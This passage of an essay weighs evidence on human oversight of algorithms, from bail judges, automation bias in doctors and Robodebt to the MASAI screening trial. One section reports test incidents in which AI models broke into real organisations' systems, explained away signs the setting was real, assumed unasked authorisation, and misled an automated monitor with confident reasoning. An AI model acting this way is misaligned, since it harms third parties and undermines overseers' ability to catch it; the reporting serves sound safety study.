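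A formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, but a tired or hurried expert may not. Experts also rarely learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct how much weight they give to facts that impress them.

Many psychologists resisted the comparison. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because every person is unique. But a patient choosing between an operation that kills one person in a hundred and another that kills one in five would be foolish to ignore those figures on the ground that she is unique and will have only one operation. She should also consider anything about her that changes the odds, so the dispute is about how well people recognise such facts.

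Doctors do better in some comparisons than Meehl's conclusion suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosis were rarely superior to doctors' own judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases while the other correctly ruled out the disease in more people. The review attributes this mostly to different thresholds, so the better method depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. A hospital has to decide how to weigh those harms before it can use a sepsis score.

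All these comparisons concern predictions that later events can confirm or refute, so they leave out decisions such as who should receive a kidney.

### Broken legs and bail

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. An equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would set the equation aside, because nobody would have thought to include broken legs in it.

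Defenders of human judgement usually have this kind of case in mind, and Aristotle made much the same point about cases that no lawmaker foresaw. But a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly keeps a person at home. When a psychiatrist sets a risk score aside because the patient "seems motivated", the motivation is harder to verify and its effect is less certain. People may see exceptions where there are none, so the way to find out whether overruling a formula helps is to check what happened afterwards.

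*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges decided whom to release before trial, and by law they could consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. A program gave each defendant points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of previous convictions, converted these into scores from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention, or 18 per cent overall.

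Comparing a judge with the program is harder than it sounds. A strict judge releases only the safest defendants, so few of them misbehave, even if the judge is poor at telling defendants apart. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. A judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, competed against a policy of releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Let *M*ⱼ be the share of the judge's released defendants who misbehaved, and *M*ₛ the share who would have misbehaved under that policy. The effect of the judge's discretion is

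Δ*M* = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ,

and a positive number means that the judge predicted worse than the program.

*M*ₛ can't be observed directly, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, and Angelova and colleagues used those judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved if released.

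On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, while the better judges generally narrowed it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

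The better and weaker judges had similar experience and politics, and they overruled the program about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the program ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain a low-risk defendant soon after hearing that someone in an unrelated case had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

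So some people do recognise real exceptions that a calculation misses, but a court could not easily put only those people in charge, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who belongs to the best 10 per cent. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The judges also had little opportunity to demonstrate their ability, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. A judge who questioned people for half an hour might discover more of what the program had missed. The result also would not apply directly to sentencing, where judges may have several aims and a decision that leads to more misconduct is not necessarily worse.

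Evidence from other settings is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm made worse hires. They also cite one in which child-abuse hotline workers were more likely to overrule scores that the software had calculated wrongly. The workers may have done so because a badly miscalculated score conflicted with what they had just heard on the telephone.

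Holding people more accountable does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defence.

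### People and AI together

Even a person who predicts worse than a machine might improve its results by catching the cases it gets wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare tasks with different scoring, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

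People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

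Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. Both used the same kind of interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mistaken one species for another, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging who is right when the AI disagrees. If this is right, people are most useful for checking AI's work on tasks they could nearly have done themselves, and they lose that advantage as AI becomes better than they are.

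Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis restricted to generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step, so the analysis may contain errors.

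Both meta-analyses set a demanding standard, because the researchers picked whichever did better, the people or the AI, after seeing the results. A hospital choosing between its doctors and a program does not know beforehand which will do better. When the two are close, chance alone can make the better one look slightly better than it is, though this probably explains little of the loss where the AI was clearly ahead. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so a hospital would still have to test its own combination of doctors and software.

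### When review raises accuracy

Simple arithmetic explains why a reviewer can help a mediocre system and harm a good one. Let *a* be the share of the AI's outputs that are correct. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. The share of decisions that are right after the review is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting the original accuracy *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, which is the same as

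*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors (*c* = 0.5) and spoils 4 per cent of the correct outputs (*w* = 0.04). The results for 1,000 cases are as follows.

| AI accuracy | Errors before review | Errors repaired | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5 | about 40 | about 45 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but the second has far fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. For this reviewer *c*/*w* is 12.5, so review stops helping once the AI is right more than about 92.6 per cent of the time. If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who catches half the errors helps only if they overturn fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs.

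The two tasks in the meta-analysis fit this account. In both, *a* was 0.73, so *c*/*w* had to exceed 2.7 for people to improve on the AI. In the bird task, accuracy rose by 17 points. Since only 27 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of them. In the hotel review task, accuracy fell by 4 points, so people must have overturned at least 5 per cent of the correct answers, and more if they also corrected any wrong ones.

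In practice, *c* and *w* will change as a system improves. The remaining errors will probably be harder to spot, and a reviewer who finds only one a month may stop looking or approve each output within seconds. Both would lower *c*. The same reviewer would also overturn fewer correct outputs, which would lower *w*. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, which leaves accuracy unchanged but still costs money and gives other people a reason to stop worrying.

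The formula counts every error equally. With the 99 per cent system, repairing five errors would outweigh introducing 40 new ones if each repaired error would have done more than about eight times as much harm as a new one. That could easily be true if the repaired errors are missed infections and the new ones are unnecessary blood tests.

The formula also does not include answerability. Someone who wants a judge to decide because litigants are entitled to an answerable judge should give that reason, instead of promising that judges will make fewer mistakes.

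Finally, *a*, *c* and *w* are averages over the cases in a test. Suppose one case in 100,000 is unlike anything in the AI's data, and the AI's answer to it would be disastrous. A test on 1,000 cases will almost certainly not include one. A reviewer who makes decisions slightly worse in ordinary cases might be worth having for that case alone, if the reviewer still notices it after tens of thousands of routine approvals.

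### Doctors who receive wrong answers

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having information that should raise doubts about it, give some idea of how large *c* is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

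These figures give *c*, the share of correct ratings after a wrong suggestion, and *w*, the share of incorrect ratings after a right one. Review stops helping when *a* reaches *c*/(*c* + *w*), shown in the last column below.

| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected (*c*) | Right suggestions overturned (*w*) | AI accuracy above which review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |
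| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |

A hospital should not adopt those thresholds. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring points on the scale, which makes *w* look worse than it would for a choice between cancer and no cancer. The AI was also imaginary and wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate. But the experiment shows how much experience matters. The experts caught more than twice as many errors as the beginners, although they still missed over half.

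Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A short course is evidently not a reliable remedy, since these doctors had just completed one and were free to ignore the model.

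People also fail to take good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but the doctors who could consult it mostly did not use what it got right.

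Diagnosing a case on paper leaves out much of what a doctor does, such as finding the relevant facts. Doctors may also be less easily swayed by AI outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before some of them saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's report, and concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted its assessments. But a trial of this kind does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error in the report.

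### Overseers and discrimination

Lawmakers often want human overseers to prevent discrimination. For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers do this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done many sums or repaid generously.

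One group decided alone. A second received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. They did not follow either closely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the grades were two points apart. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. They tended to favour women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. Their own preferences for one gender or nationality affected their choices equally in all three groups.

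Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI still changed which applicants lost out. Even when people ignore most of a machine's advice, its bias can affect their decisions, because a slight push in the same direction adds up over thousands of them. The experiment may exaggerate how often professionals reject good advice, since a few euros is a weak incentive for choosing carefully between strangers in a table. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a warning about discrimination made no difference to how far people followed the AI.

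In interviews afterwards, some participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they were supposed to overrule the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. These complaints are sensible, since people can't be expected to correct for an employer's bias if the employer hasn't told them that this is their job, and they will struggle to improve without seeing the results of their decisions.

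### Ben Green's critique of oversight policies

Results like these led the researcher Ben Green to argue that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and the most demanding require oversight to be "meaningful".

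Green objects that an agency can satisfy the restrictions on fully automated decisions by adding somebody who approves everything. Discretion does not help if people use it badly, and he cites evidence that American judges overrule risk scores mostly to detain people, and more often when the defendant is Black. Policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, but they tend to ask overseers to understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much. Green reports that explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. London police using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches three times as often as the matches were correct.

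Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight does harm. It reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe, and it moves the blame from the officials who bought the tool to the clerk or judge who uses it. His example is a 2016 ruling by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, which let judges consult a program called COMPAS that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the program's errors, and upheld a man's sentence on the ground that he would have received the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if judges would pass the same sentences without it, and that it can improve sentences only by influencing them, which means its errors will influence them too.

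Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using any algorithm it doesn't trust without frequent overrides. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify using an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the algorithm before the agency could adopt it. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers similarly proposed that the law require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had practised with it repeatedly.

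Green's case is persuasive about untested oversight, but less so as a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because the hotline workers and the best bail judges did so successfully. Green himself mentions the hotline. His remedy also depends on the judgement of the officials who justify a tool and the citizens who approve it. They could judge badly too, but they would decide once, with time and evidence that a clerk deciding cases all day lacks. Green's argument is therefore mainly about where human judgement belongs, and he would move the most important decision from single cases to an agency's choice of tools.

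### Designs that help reviewers

Some changes to the reviewer's task do seem to work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests and an accuracy rating for each case, with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of verdicts from three language models from different families. Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

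The margin of uncertainty runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial also had errors in half of all cases, far more than a doctor would normally meet. The doctors used more calculation to see where to apply their judgement. Davidovic's worry that supervisors end up relying on a second tool applies here, since an error shared by all three models would get a green light.

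The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation. The update doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gain, and helping people do better than they would alone is easier than helping them outperform a good machine. An explanation is most likely to help when the reader can check it quickly, as with a quotation from a document open on the same screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify.

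Dividing the work is more promising than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways, so this needs a direct test. The idea at least fits the broken leg example. A nurse might record whether a patient has just had an operation, which the nurse can see but is not in the program's data, and let the program combine that fact with the rest.

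The Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving reviewers guidance on when to overrule the AI, a way to record their reasons, and regular information about their own results and biases. It also recommends that organisations monitor the decisions that people and AI reach together, instead of testing only the AI. The experiment did not test these measures. Monitoring joint decisions is still worth adopting, because an organisation that records the AI's original output, the reviewer's decision and what happened later can often calculate *c* and *w*.

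It may also help to send the reviewer fewer cases. Suppose the system with 99 per cent accuracy can flag 20 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and that these include 8 of the 10 errors. Only 60 per cent of the flagged outputs are right, so *c*/*w* needs to exceed just 1.5. The reviewer from the earlier example would repair four errors and probably introduce none or one. That would leave about six or seven errors, compared with about 45 if the reviewer checked everything. This depends on the system flagging the right cases, and it cannot flag a case because of a broken leg that it has no record of. To find out what the system is missing, an organisation could have people examine a random sample of the unflagged cases without first seeing the AI's answer.

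## What deployed systems and incidents show, stage by stage

A person who checks outputs one at a time can correct only the mistakes that are visible in a single output. Many well-documented failures of automated systems began earlier, when someone chose what a program should predict or decided to deploy it. Such cases are relevant to step 4 of the five-step argument because the records sometimes show which decision caused the harm and whether anyone could have made a better one.

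### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complicated illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

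The program's developers had to choose a label, the quantity that a model learns to predict, and they chose the cost of a patient's future care. Cost was a convenient label because insurance claims already record it and ill people usually cost more than healthy ones. But Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. A program that predicts costs accurately will therefore make Black patients look healthier than they are.

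Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. On average, the Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses than the White patients (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12 per cent more. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and at that cut-off Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

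The hospital referred the other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received further information and considered whether the programme would help. Black patients still made up only 18.2 per cent of the programme, which suggests that the doctors corrected little of the bias. They were badly placed to correct it because the hospital did not refer patients with lower scores, and a doctor who looks at one patient at a time cannot see a gap that appears only in a comparison of thousands of patients with the same score.

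Whoever chose the label could have prevented the harm, and so could a tester who compared scores with illness in each group. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the program would have passed a conventional accuracy check, because cost is easy to measure and the program predicted it well. Somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. The remedy was fairly simple. HealthExec reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84 per cent by retraining the program on a combination of health and cost.

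*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The size of the gap may well differ elsewhere, but any program that uses cost as a proxy for illness will have the same problem wherever access to care is unequal. The case supports step 3, since choosing a label took judgement. It is weaker support for step 5, because people were already choosing the label and chose badly.

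### Models that build and check models

AI companies now give AI much of the work of developing AI, including writing three-quarters of Google's new code. Percentages for testing and training are harder to find, but Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of some failed cybersecurity tests describes how the company divides this work between people and AI.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its models for incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which its model Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 working years to review them. In follow-up experiments, an AI auditor built scenarios to test a model, and another model graded the tested model's behaviour. Researchers designed the graders and read the outputs they flagged, but could not check all the grading by hand.

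People still make some of the most important decisions in training. Much of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and rewards shape its later behaviour. AI classifiers search the training episodes for signs of misbehaviour, while staff decide which tasks to include and what to reward. When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5, it made two versions. The first trained on some tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The second trained without these tasks and also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

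The company now considers it a mistake to have left out those tasks. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The people who chose between the versions had to use judgement to weigh usefulness against a faint warning. They were involved at the right stage and had the authority to choose differently, but they lacked evidence that emerged only afterwards.

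People also disagree about whether it is safe to hand over so much of the work. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

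### Tests that reached real systems

The tests that went wrong were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. An outside partner built the environments. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they could reach the internet. In four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems. The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of them in July. The September assessment added the fourth and examined the models' reasoning more closely.

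Mythos 5 encountered a lot of evidence that it was on the real internet. Its written reasoning usually described this evidence as part of an elaborate simulation, or briefly considered that it might be real and then explained it away. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence, without the surrounding history, to fresh copies of the model, which took 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but continued much as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

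Two other models failed differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part and hardly ever asked whether anyone had authorised the attack.

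The Mythos 5 incident fits well with Brian Cantwell Smith's view that someone with judgement gives up a representation of the world when the world contradicts it, since this model kept treating its environment as a simulation while the evidence against that accumulated. The incident fits his USB stick example less well. The computer in that example cannot detect any difference between the right stick and the wrong one, whereas here the differences were plain and copies of the model recognised most of them. So the model could tell signs of the real world from signs of a simulation, but it did not act on the difference once it was committed to a plan. People who have spent hours on a plan also explain away bad news, although Anthropic thought that how far Mythos 5 went would probably have alerted a human participant.

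The incidents also don't show that the weakness is permanent. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. Since they were right, the experiment cannot show whether they would have recognised a real setting. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

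People could have prevented the incidents with fairly little effort when they set up the tests. In its July account, Anthropic mentions checking every route to the internet beforehand and telling the models which systems were in scope. Giving the models a working way to quit would also have helped. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so was broken. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and allowed the model to quit, it always did so soon after losing its original target.

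Anthropic also concluded that somebody watching the logs could have noticed the problem sooner. Approving every action would have been much harder, since the Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 of them. The approver might also have been misled by the model's confident remarks about a simulation, as one of Anthropic's automated monitors was when tested on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed that reasoning. Anthropic's own staff wrote in July that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. In September they admitted that they should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what it said.

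These results also suggest that people cannot always exercise judgement in advance by writing instructions. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came just before the model's next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came in between. A sealed network would not have depended on the model following a reminder.

### Robodebt

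Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used no machine learning. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme around "income averaging". Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt.

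Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the full year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have earned that much in every fortnight on benefits and reported none of it. The student owes nothing, even though the division is correct and the department's data may contain no errors.

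Information Age reports that about 526,000 people received debt notices, while Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. The government sometimes passed their supposed debts to private collectors. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, wrote that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money", as quoted by LSJ.

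People made the decisions around this automatic step: they designed the scheme, approved it and kept it going. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports Holmes's finding that the head of the department knew income averaging would require a change in the law and did nothing about it, although a member of staff had tried to warn her. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. In a later statement, the Prime Minister of Australia blamed ministers for ignoring victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. The Prime Minister's party had been in opposition at the time, but the warnings are not in doubt.

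A decision before deployment to obey the law would have prevented all of the unlawful debts. Human decisions on individual claims would also have helped, because officials who compared each debt with fortnightly payslips would have prevented many of them. Members of an appeals tribunal did judge individual claims well and repeatedly rejected debts that relied on averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued for everyone else. Monitoring is meant to treat such rulings as evidence about the whole scheme, but nobody with the power to stop it did so.

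The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019. According to the library record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it settled a class action the following year and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes says she had expected to discover how such an unreliable method got into a government scheme, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Adding judgement at one stage does little when people at several stages have reasons not to use it.

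### A refusal every 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna used a program that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the procedures the company would pay for. If they did not match, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could refuse it. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

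These doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because a refusal needed their signature, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The radiologists in the experiments on automation bias looked at the mammogram before agreeing with the machine. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed claims in batches, so whoever drew up the list of acceptable procedures had already made the decisions.

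Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said it used the process for common, low-cost procedures that patients had already received, so nobody went without care. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If the list was good and the claims were simple, most refusals may have been right, and the doctors' signatures then added little except an appearance of medical judgement. If the list was bad, it needed correcting, or doctors needed enough time and information to disagree with it. The people who designed the procedure could have made either change, which a doctor working through a queue of thousands could not easily have done alone.

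### Mammograms with fewer readings

All these cases became known because somebody found something wrong, so they can show how systems fail but not how often. Most also lack a comparison group. It is unclear how many false debts Australian officials would have raised by hand, or how many good claims Cigna's doctors would have refused after reading the files. Anthropic noted in July that its incidents were not part of a controlled comparison either. Its total of seven runs among 481 million transcripts gives no useful failure rate, because most of those transcripts did not come from cybersecurity tests with an accidental internet connection.

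A randomised trial avoids both problems. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. AI-supported screening took 44 per cent fewer readings than standard screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

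The main danger of using fewer readings is that radiologists might miss cancers. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026.

| Result | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
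|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but chance could easily explain the difference. The range of uncertainty runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect might be a large improvement or a modest increase. Much of the publicity, including the report in ecancer, nonetheless presented the result as a 12 per cent reduction. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than usual, and it passed because the top of the range is just below that limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that fewer readings did not make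 screening much worse, but only weak evidence that they reduced interval cancers.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If AI screening had found those additional cancers while the rate of interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or about 78 per cent. Some of the additional cancers may have been dangerous ones that doctors would otherwise have found years later, but others might never have caused harm.

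MASAI shows that screening did not require a second human judgement on every mammogram, at least with this system and these radiologists. The AI selected which mammograms got a second reading, using a cut-off that people had set in advance. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI can screen women alone.

### Cars without drivers

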